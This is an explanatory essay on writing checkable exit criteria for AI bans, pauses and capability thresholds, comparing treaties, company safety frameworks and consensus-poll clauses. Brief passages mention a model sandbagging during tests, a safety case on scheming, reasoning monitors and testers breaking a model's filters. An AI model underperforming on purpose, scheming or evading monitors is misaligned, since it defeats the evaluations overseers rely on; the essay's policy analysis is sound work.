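# Writing Checkable Exit Criteria for Precautionary Restrictions on AI Systems

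## What an exit criterion is and what it must contain

A precautionary restriction on an AI system is a ban, pause or limit that a government or company imposes because of a possible but unproven harm. An exit criterion is a condition, written in advance, that ends or loosens the restriction when it is met. The criterion is checkable if two informed people with opposing interests would reach the same verdict from the same evidence.

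The opposed interests belong in the definition because the stakes are large on both sides. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects companies invested in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to try hard to satisfy an exit condition, regardless of its intent. Other parties may spend resources on keeping the restriction in force even after safe development is possible. Finke also reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. These treaties mostly set out how a state may leave while the goal is still unmet, so they offer little for drafters of an AI restriction to copy.

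### Bans, pauses and capability thresholds

A ban forbids an activity outright, and one that its sponsors intend to be permanent needs no exit criterion, because no evidence is meant to end it. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the US senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in most fields. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills with the same aim in the United States and the United Kingdom. Such a ban can still end, because a legislature can repeal a statute, and Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the parties can end any treaty if all of them consent. The ban then ends through negotiation, with no test agreed beforehand.

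A pause stops or slows an activity temporarily, so it presupposes an end. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that he put a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses at the easy end and a "full pacing, or even 'pause'" at the hard end. Sam Altman of OpenAI insisted that pacing does not mean stopping.

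A pause can also restrict an input, such as the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, which is the case Finke analyses. Models would keep improving under such a cap through better data and algorithms, and governments could loosen it in steps by raising the limit. Finke therefore distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens the restriction, from a termination condition, which ends it permanently. An exit criterion can be either, and its text should specify which.

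A capability-threshold commitment is a developer's promise to hold back a model, or to stop training it, if the model reaches a stated level of ability before suitable protections exist. Developers publish these promises in frontier safety policies, documents that set out which model abilities call for which protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment (release to users), and eight contain conditions for halting development. The thresholds most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

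### The trigger and the exit

The trigger is the finding or event that starts a restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example: if a model can meaningfully assist novices in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

Negating the trigger usually does not produce a workable exit criterion. A model that can help a novice build a weapon keeps that ability after the company has put filters around it. Only the protection has changed, so the evidence for lifting the restriction has to concern the protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) accordingly recommends setting thresholds in pairs. Once a model crosses a threshold on an indicator of risk, the developer must meet a matching threshold on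 an indicator of how well the protections work, and must pause if it cannot.

The gap between trigger and exit can be even wider for pauses. Huamani and Chan report that the September 2026 calls for a slowdown came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. No test result would directly reverse a trigger like that, so whoever drafts such a pause has to work out from scratch what would show that it is no longer needed.

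Existing policies cover the exit in less detail than the trigger. METR identifies nine elements common to these policies, of which two are conditions for halting and none is a condition for resuming. Several companies instead put the condition for resuming in an "until" phrase at the end of a halting clause.

The evidence for an exit will usually come from model evaluations and safety cases. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, testers may give it biology questions written by experts, or measure how much further novices get with its help. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to industries where failure can kill, in which engineers maintain the document from the start of development until they retire the system. The safety case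 has to explain why the evaluation results support its conclusion.

### Two ways to be wrong

Wrongful release means lifting a restriction while the danger remains. Wrongful retention means keeping it after the danger has gone, or after evidence has shown there was none. In statistical terms, if the starting assumption is that the system is dangerous, wrongful release is a type I error (rejecting a true assumption) and wrongful retention is a type II error (failing to reject a false one).

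*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) explains that, for a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter rule against one error makes the other more likely. In an invented example, testers attack a model 100 times, and a dangerous model gives way to 5% of attacks while an acceptable one gives way to 1%. If the rule allows release after at most two failures, a dangerous model will pass about 12% of the time and an acceptable one will stay restricted about 8% of the time. If the rule allows no failures, the dangerous model will pass less than 1% of the time, but the acceptable one will stay restricted 63% of the time. More evidence can make both errors less likely. With 400 attacks and at most ten failures allowed, each occurs less than 1% of the time.

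Running more attacks reduces only errors due to chance. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* warns that errors due to bias are hard to detect and that researchers usually cannot quantify them. If the attacks are weaker than those of real criminals, a test with 4,000 of them will be as falsely reassuring as one with 400. More attacks also won't help if the model deliberately underperforms during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

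Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. It counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if authorities had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95% on the scale used) that the risk was absent. Four cases qualified, including the American warning label on saccharin. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. In another third, the science was still unsettled, and people had misread a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

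Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original version of this count used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as real. The objection has some force, because the result depends heavily on the standard of proof. If nobody carries out the decisive study, a needless restriction can never enter the tally. The count of four is therefore weak evidence that wrongful retention is rare, but better evidence that people cannot agree on when a restriction became unnecessary unless somebody set the standard of proof beforehand.

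Wrongful retention and wrongful release also differ in how much harm they do. Hansen and Tickner found that the harm from their four false positives was mainly economic, although the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu also led to some deaths. Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. It is therefore reasonable to tolerate more wrongful retention than wrongful release where the feared harm is grave. Medical researchers accept a similar imbalance. Gan reports that, by convention, they allow a 5% chance of a type I error and a 20% chance of a type II error. The drafter of a restriction should state the balance, since otherwise the person who applies the criterion will choose it.

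### The seven parts

A complete exit criterion has seven parts.

1. The claim to be shown. This is the statement about the world that has to be true before the restriction ends. Stelling and colleagues list the claims on which safety cases for frontier AI typically rest: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that protections prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Each calls for different evidence, so the criterion must commit to one or more of them.

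2. The measure. This is what testers observe or count, and it is rarely the claim itself. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, that is, of covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the evaluations observed behaviour in specific tasks, whereas the claim concerned the absence of dangerous capabilities inside the model. Task scores were a surrogate measure, something easy to measure that stands in for what matters. A criterion may have to use one, but it should then give the reason for trusting it.

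3. The threshold. This is the value of the measure that counts as success. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company policies, none reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

4. The test method and the amount of evidence. Finke recounts an experiment in which paid testers spent some 3,000 hours in total trying to make a protected model produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to anyone, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. A criterion of "no tester defeats all ten cases" would have given opposite verdicts depending on who was allowed to try.

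5. Who tests and who decides. In the company policies it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto over it, according to Stelling and colleagues. Naming the decider is not enough if the threshold is missing. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, observe that the US drug regulator works without explicit decision criteria, and that outsiders therefore struggle to tell undue influence from legitimate discretion when they contest an approval.

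6. The deadline and the default. The deadline is the date by which someone must decide. The default is what happens to the restriction if nobody does. If it lapses, inaction risks wrongful release; if it continues, wrongful retention. Drafters easily leave this part half finished. In the treaty that Finke proposes, the parties have five years to agree on relaxation conditions, after which they may extend the treaty by two years or terminate it. Finke writes that the treaty "should end after 5 years", so presumably it lapses if they agree on neither course, but a treaty text would have to settle the point.

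7. The rule for reimposing the restriction or changing the criterion. New evidence may show that the release was a mistake, and experience may show that the test was a poor one. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments over time without clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat. The texts also change fast. METR's comparison of December 2025 quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a criterion needs to know which version governs.

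Of the seven elements, the threshold can reasonably wait if nobody can yet justify one. Finke argues that conditions that are easier to verify are generally less accurate, meaning that they track the real danger less well, and ranks accuracy above ease of verification. A precise test is useless if it measures the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues likewise concede that vague wording may be pragmatic while the science is immature. These are much weaker reasons to leave out the decider, the deadline or the default, because none of those depends on a scientific result. Finke's own proposal postpones the conditions but still fixes a date and an organisation for drafting them.

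### A sentence that lacks most of them

Suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model, and the order describes the model as "suspended until adequate safeguards are in place". This example is invented, but Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, has a similar pause clause. The order uses safeguard language, which names a goal but gives no test for whether it has been reached. Here is how the wording compares with the seven parts.

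| Part | What the sentence supplies |
|---|---|
| Claim to be shown | A fragment. Safeguards must exist, but against which harm? And must they work, or only be installed? |
| Measure | Missing |
| Threshold | Missing. "Adequate" marks the place where a value should stand |
| Test method and amount of evidence | Missing. The wording does not even require a test |
| Who tests and who decides | Missing |
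| Deadline and default | No deadline. "Until" implies that the suspension continues if nobody acts |
| Reimposing or changing | Missing |

Suppose an order restricts an AI system until adequate safeguards are in place. The company installs a filter and declares the condition met. A critic then breaks the filter and declares the condition unmet, because the safeguards are inadequate. Both are reading the order correctly. If the regulator sides with the company, the result may be wrongful release. If it sides with the critic, the company can build a better filter and the critic can look for another way through, and the order doesn't specify when this process must end.

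## Choosing what ends the restriction: a date, an event, a test or a later decision

A restriction can end on a date, after an event, after a test result, or when somebody decides to end it. The drafter has to choose among these before working on the wording. Finke provides the fullest comparison, assessing seven kinds of exit for a treaty that caps computing power.

### How existing treaties end

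Lacking criteria for ending the whole agreement, the treaties in Finke's survey rely on dates and on rights to leave.

| Treaty | Stated duration | How a party may leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years or so | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | "Extraordinary events" | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew in 2003 |
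| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | "Extraordinary events" | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | "Extraordinary events", 3 months' notice | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) on the ozone layer | None stated | After 4 years, with a year's notice | Nobody has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years, then a 5-year extension | "Extraordinary events", 6 months' notice | The Soviet Union collapsed, and later treaties replaced it |
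| New START (2010) | 10 years, then up to 5 more | "Extraordinary events", 3 months' notice | Extended once; Russia suspended its participation; now expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | None stated | After 3 years, with a year's notice | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | "Extraordinary events", 12 months' notice | Nobody has left |

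The phrase "extraordinary events" comes from a standard treaty clause that lets a state leave if it decides that such events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Other parties can check that the state gave notice and stated a reason, but they may still dispute the result. Many states, for example, do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President Bush argued that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. He did not have to show that the arms race the treaty was meant to prevent was no longer a danger. A withdrawal clause protects the party that wants to leave, so its use is poor evidence that the restriction has become unnecessary.

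### Grading the exits

Finke grades each exit on four properties. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. Verifiability, which is close to checkability, is how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is a state's freedom to withdraw if its own assessment changes. Precedent is whether earlier treaties used the same kind of exit successfully.

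| Exit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No exit condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
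| Criteria written later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. It also includes expert consensus, which is one way to judge whether preparedness is sufficient.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, that governments fear AI roughly as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect large economic gains once development can safely resume. If governments feared AI less, the other three properties would count for more. The order also suits treaties better than domestic law. A company subject to a national regulator has no sovereignty to preserve, and it can take the regulator to court, so a domestic drafter has good reason to put verifiability second.

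The grades are one author's qualitative judgements, and some are doubtful. Finke rates the precedent for having no exit condition as low in the text but medium in the table. "Medium" also seems too high for the accuracy of an incident count, as explained below. Still, progress in preparedness is the only condition that scores high on the property Finke ranks first, and most pause proposals include some version of that condition.

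### Dates and notice periods

A date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on evidence, and the danger may pass sooner or last longer. Companies that expect a restriction to lapse can spend the wait preparing to resume quickly, and Finke notes that the renewal vote gives lobbyists a target. On this view, a date is mainly useful as a stopgap until someone writes a better condition.

The best-known pause proposal set no end date, although it is often remembered as having one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months", which set a minimum length but no maximum. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", but it did not specify whose confidence would count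 or how anyone would establish it.

The campaign group PauseAI rejects a time limit. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that a fixed-length pause could let less careful companies catch up with more careful ones. The group argues that a pause lasting until developers can show how to build AI safely would avoid this problem, because the companies that had caught up would have to meet the same condition.

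Proposals also differ on how quickly a state may leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, to cover the case where a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to match its members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a member with a longer notice period might be overtaken before it was free to respond. Four months is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, ask for twelve months. They fear that one departure could set off a race, and they want the departing state to have time to assure the others that it will not build superintelligence. A drafter has to decide whether an outsider catching up or a member breaking away is the greater danger.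 If the treaty covered every country able to build frontier AI, the case for four months would largely disappear, and Finke says the treaty should then have no withdrawal clause.

### Events, tests and safeguards

Incident counts are better suited to keeping a restriction in place than to justifying its end, because a restriction that works also prevents the incidents that would show it was needed. A quiet period under a cap on computing power is weak evidence of what would happen without the cap. Someone who opposes lifting the restriction could also cause incidents deliberately. Zero incidents is an unrealistic threshold. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of which it attributed to malicious actors. A drafter could set a maximum rate for incidents of a defined severity, but would need a rule for deciding whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer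 was to blame.

Another possible event is the creation of an institution. One of Scher and colleagues' conditions is that a globally monitored AI project exists and "proceeds with due caution". Observers could easily verify that the project existed, but they would have no test for "due caution". The project would still need its own rules for when to slow down. If the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could keep the restriction in force by staying out.

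A conditional pause begins only when a model shows a dangerous ability in tests, and it usually ends when the model passes another test. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which one model's failure also obliges other developers to pause work on similar models. They may resume when "certain safety thresholds are reached". Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the threshold for resuming higher than the one that triggered the pause, so that the model must pass harder and more varied evaluations than those it failed. This is sensible because the developer has by then seen the first evaluations and may have fixed only what they measured. But Alaga and Schuett define neither threshold and expect whoever makes the decision to need discretion. In the four versions of their scheme, the decision belongs to each developer, the developers together, an auditor or a regulator.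 The length of a pause could therefore depend on which of them interprets the thresholds.

OpenAI has made several newer proposals. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), called in September for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "unless and until it can be done safely". This exit condition has no measure of safety, no threshold and no one assigned to decide whether it has been met.

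On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a checkable condition, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. This identifies the kind of evidence required, but the example would still need a performance standard, since a successor might exist and work badly. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking models to deteriorate as models improve, so a monitor that passed at the first limit might fail at the next.

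The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into units differently. Anthropic's models use more units per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per unit and makes them appear closer to any fixed limit. Measuring perplexity per character would remove this distortion, but the agreement would have to specify that method. The problem affects where the restriction begins, so agreeing on the monitoring milestone that ends the restriction would not solve it.

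A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a broader version, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026). The second of its two principles is again about safeguards. It would require showing that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each capability threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor models, but do not say where it should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Downes's commentary of the same title as the post, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a text meant to start a negotiation, but nobody could use the proposal's present wording to decide whether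 to lift a restriction.

A pause can also end when other rules replace it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, as a stopgap "until measures that allow resuming training are implemented". The halt would end when the next set of rules took effect, which observers could verify from the public record. Those rules might require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, or they might allow only models at least nine months old to assist AI research.

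In the long term, the AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require this to stay below 1% a month. Such a ceiling needs no separate exit, since a company may proceed whenever its estimate is low enough. But the ceiling is only as reliable as the estimates, and 1% a month is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran that risk every month, the chance of catastrophe within 18 months would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the 1% limit is enormously high, and offers it as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

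### What "broad scientific consensus" would need

Several proposals make expert agreement the condition for ending a restriction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". PauseAI wants to wait for "a broad consensus that we know how to develop frontier AIs safely". Scher and colleagues, as Finke quotes them, ask for an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work.

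As they stand, these phrases are not checkable. A company could produce a letter from 500 supportive scientists, and its critics could reply with 500 others. To settle the matter, a drafter has to specify who is polled, on what question, what share must agree and how often the poll takes place. An illustrative clause might read:

> The prohibition ends when two consecutive annual polls succeed. For each poll, an independent statistics agency draws a random sample of researchers who have published at least two papers at the listed conferences in the past three years and have no financial interest in an AI developer. A poll succeeds if at least 400 people respond, they make up at least 80% of the sample, and at least 83.5% of them give a probability below 1 in 1,000 that a system meeting the definition in Annex A, built under the safety protocol in Annex B, would kill a million people or escape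 human control within ten years.

The outcome may depend on who is asked. Specialists in AI safety and researchers who build more capable models could give very different answers, so a drafter can require a majority in each group. Excluding people with a financial interest removes an obvious bias, but it also removes many of those who know the most advanced systems best. The publication rule gives companies a reason to fund sympathetic researchers, so the agency should publish the make-up of the pool every year.

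The question has to specify the kind of system and how it would be built. If a poll asked only whether superintelligence "can be developed safely", some respondents would answer yes because they think it possible in principle, and others would answer no because they distrust today's companies. Finke considers asking an expert council to compare the risk of extinction with and without the treaty over, say, 25 years. As printed, Finke's rule would end the treaty if the risk is substantially lower with the treaty in place. A drafter would want the reverse, and this kind of slip is easy to make and could be disastrous in a legal text.

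The required share of 83.5% allows for chance. Suppose the sponsors want at least 80% of the whole population to agree. If exactly 80% do, a poll of 400 people will still show 83.5% or more about 4% of the time. The response rate also affects how much a result of 83.5% establishes. If 80% of the sample responds, at least two thirds of the sample agree, even if everyone who didn't respond disagrees. If only 20% responds, as few as 17% of the sample might agree.

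Repeating the poll makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck. If opinion stayed at 80% for a decade and one successful poll were enough, the prohibition would have about a 36% chance of ending by accident. Requiring two successes in a row reduces this to less than 2%, but polling every month would raise the chance again.

The clause is now checkable, but it measures what researchers believe, and they may be wrong. The figures of 80% and 1 in 1,000 are political choices that no survey method can determine. "Strong public buy-in" would need a similar clause, perhaps with a referendum instead of a poll. Finke would like a survey of American and Chinese experts on which AI risks are serious and which remedies look promising, but expects that the answers at present would be contradictory, with no clear majority. A consensus criterion written today would therefore probably keep a restriction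 in force for some time, which is presumably what its supporters intend.

PauseAI gives a second exit condition on the same page, saying that development should resume when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. Researchers might reach consensus without a proof, or someone might produce a proof that most researchers consider irrelevant to the real danger. A drafter who uses both conditions should state whether either is enough or both are necessary.

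### Leaving the criteria for later

Finke's own recommendation is the five-year treaty with a possible two-year extension. It leaves the choice of what ends the restriction to an organisation that would draft relaxation conditions during the term. Those conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. In the meantime, a party could leave the treaty on four months' notice.

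There are good reasons to wait. Researchers may learn from the restriction itself, for instance by seeing whether safety research advances or stalls under it, and experts may come to agree on more. Finke also cites the ozone treaties as a precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later.

The ozone negotiations are a weaker precedent for Finke's plan than they appear, because those governments postponed the restrictions, whereas Finke would impose the restriction first and postpone setting the exit conditions. Companies could keep producing the chemicals during the ozone talks, so supporters of controls needed an agreement to restrict them. Under Finke's plan, a party that wanted the cap to lapse could reject every proposed condition and wait for the term to end. Governments may also find it harder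 to agree after five years than at the start, because they will then know which country would gain most from release. The grading table gives postponement no score for accuracy or verifiability, because both depend entirely on the conditions the organisation eventually writes. The table therefore can't show that postponement does well on the property Finke considers most important.

Leaving the exit criteria to a later body defers the vagueness unless the founding text limits what that body may produce. The US Endangered Species Act contains such a limit. Once the government lists a species as endangered or threatened, the responsible agency must write a recovery plan. Since 1988 the plan has had to include, as far as practicable, "objective, measurable criteria" that would lead to the species' removal from the list. The statute specifies the kind of criteria required and lets specialists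 set the numbers.

Compliance has been uneven. *By the Numbers* (Neel, Leidner and colleagues, 2012) examined recovery plans covering 1,173 species and found that they treated removal from the list as possible for only 74%. *A Framework for Developing Objective and Measurable Recovery Criteria for Threatened and Endangered Species* (Himes Boor, 2014) concluded from earlier reviews that many criteria lacked numbers with a clear biological rationale. Neither the Act nor the agencies' guidance had defined "objective, measurable". Himes Boor proposed six minimum standards: a numerical threshold, a period over which the species must meet it, the population it covers, a sampling procedure, a level of statistical significance, and evidence that meeting the criterion reduces the risk of extinction. An AI statute could include a similar list from the start.

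Good criteria may still have no legal force. In 2008 the US Fish and Wildlife Service removed the West Virginia northern flying squirrel from the endangered species list, although it had not met the criteria in its recovery plan. An environmental group sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the removal, ruling that the plan did not bind the agency. The agency argued that newer evidence showed the squirrel was secure, and it may well have been right. But anyone who had used the published criteria to predict the decision would have been wrong. A drafter who postpones AI exit criteria should therefore say whether they will bind the decision-maker once they exist, and when new evidence may override them.

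### The case for no exit

Supporters of permanent bans have a serious argument against all of these devices. Every test sometimes passes a dangerous system, and the chance of a wrongful release grows each time developers are allowed to try again. Where a single mistake could be irreversible, even a small error rate may be unacceptable. An exit criterion also gives companies a reason to keep their teams and hardware ready and to lobby over the wording, because they can expect a market to open once they satisfy it. A credible permanent ban removes much of that incentive. There is precedent for such a ban in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no end date and which no state has left.

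Some people would oppose superintelligence even if it were shown to be safe. They may not want humanity to share the world with something far more capable, or to depend on its goodwill. No evaluation could settle that objection, because it concerns what kind of future people should choose. Altman and Brockman partly accept this when they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

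The main drawback is that the ban may stay in place after it is no longer justified. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that AI development could become taboo and humanity would permanently lose its benefits, including help against other existential risks. If a later legislature tries to repeal the ban, supporters of repeal will have no agreed standard of evidence to invoke.

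Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how likely and how reversible the feared harm is. Sponsors who conclude that no evidence should end the restriction should openly write a permanent ban. Many developers think provably safe AI is unattainable, so a ban that lasts until someone achieves it may be permanent in practice and still cause repeated disputes over whether a particular proof is good enough.

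## Replacing safeguard language with a measurable condition

If a restriction is to end on a test result, the drafter has to turn a goal such as "safe enough" into something testers can observe. Drafters can start from the conditions that frontier safety policies set for training or releasing a model above a capability threshold. Since METR listed these policies in December 2025, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta have issued new versions, and OpenAI now has a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework.

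### What five developers require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not release the model without extra measures that "sufficiently minimize risk".

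Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets "critical capability levels". A model that reaches one needs a safety case, and Google releases it only after finding that protections have brought the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". Google considers how well the protections work, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models already offer and how often related harms have occurred. It gives these factors no weights and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

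Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as robust as its present ones, including filters at least as good as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also recommends a broader standard to every developer, a "strong argument" that such a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a flat commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept risk acceptable.

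Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers models that would substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta will develop or deploy such a model when its safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". xAI (2026), in a framework effective from 30 June, promises to proceed only if a model's risks "are determined to be acceptable".

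| Developer | Condition for public release | Condition for further training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Measures that "sufficiently minimize risk" | Remaining risk "within acceptable levels" |
| Google | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level", and adequate security | Adequate security |
| Anthropic | For chemical and biological weapons, protections at least as robust as today's | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |
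| xAI | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | The same |
| Meta | Safeguards "defined, implemented, and validated" | The same |

Meta's wording comes closest to describing acts that an outsider could verify. An outsider could check whether a safeguard is documented and whether it is running. "Validated" is harder to check, because Meta chooses evaluations to suit each model instead of using a fixed set. Anthropic's promise at least includes a comparison, since a tester could run the same attacks against the old filters and the new ones.

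xAI's condition is the weakest on its face, because xAI can satisfy it by making a determination. Two of its sentences on remaining risk also match OpenAI's word for word. In both, the company undertakes to review its "risk tiers" before accepting the risk, but OpenAI's framework lists tiers and xAI's lists none.

OpenAI goes further than the others by setting in advance the test scores that would suggest a model has reached a new tier, and by treating a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule that out. But those scores, which aren't in the tier descriptions, apply only to the trigger. OpenAI has no matching score for the measures that would allow release.

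### How SaferAI scored the policies

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve policies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact entry. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

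A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not copying one another. Copying helps least with thresholds, since the best practices combined reach only 39% in the part of the study that covers risk tolerance and measurement, against 75% for governance. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods still in development. A drafter can copy a decent model for a clause on who decides, but will have to write most of the thresholds from scratch.

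Commitments to halt development are weaker than METR's count of eight in twelve policies suggests. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify major steps, including pauses, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Companies also tend to promise to develop protections rather than specify them beforehand.

The study scores documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. It also records whether a commitment is present regardless of its quality, so a poorly chosen number could receive credit. The scoring required judgement throughout. Four of the five developers above have replaced their texts, so the ranking may be out of date, although the new wording gives little reason to expect much higher scores for thresholds.

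### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

The study's most useful idea for a drafter is to pair two thresholds. One applies to a risk indicator, such as how much the AI model helps a novice, and the other to a control indicator, which measures how well the protections work. The developer has to justify the pair by using a model of how the harm would occur to show that protections at the required level keep the remaining risk within a declared tolerance.

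The share of attempts that protections must stop depends on how often attempts would succeed without them and how many successes the government will tolerate. In an invented example, ten groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon with a certain AI model, and a group with full use of the model would succeed 2% of the time. Without protections, that would mean one success every five years. If the government will tolerate one per century, the protections have to stop 95% of the groups. Now suppose a stronger model raises the success rate to 10%. The protections must then stop 99% of the groups, and the old 95% threshold would let through five times as many as the government's limit allows.

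Most company texts contain only the risk half of such a pair. OpenAI's tiers and Google's capability levels describe dangerous abilities in some detail but set no measurable standard for the filters and monitoring meant to contain them. Google does recommend a level of security against theft for each capability level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. But it may also accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for instance because that security matches what others apply to similar models.

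Anthropic's comparison with its first classifiers is a control indicator, but Anthropic states no link between it and a tolerance. The comparison would show that protections had not got worse, which is reassuring only if the original protections were good enough.

### From a goal to a measure

OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize risk" can serve as an example to rewrite. The drafter has to name the harm route, choose what to observe, set the number and fix the test conditions. The order matters because the drafter can't set a meaningful number before knowing what it counts.

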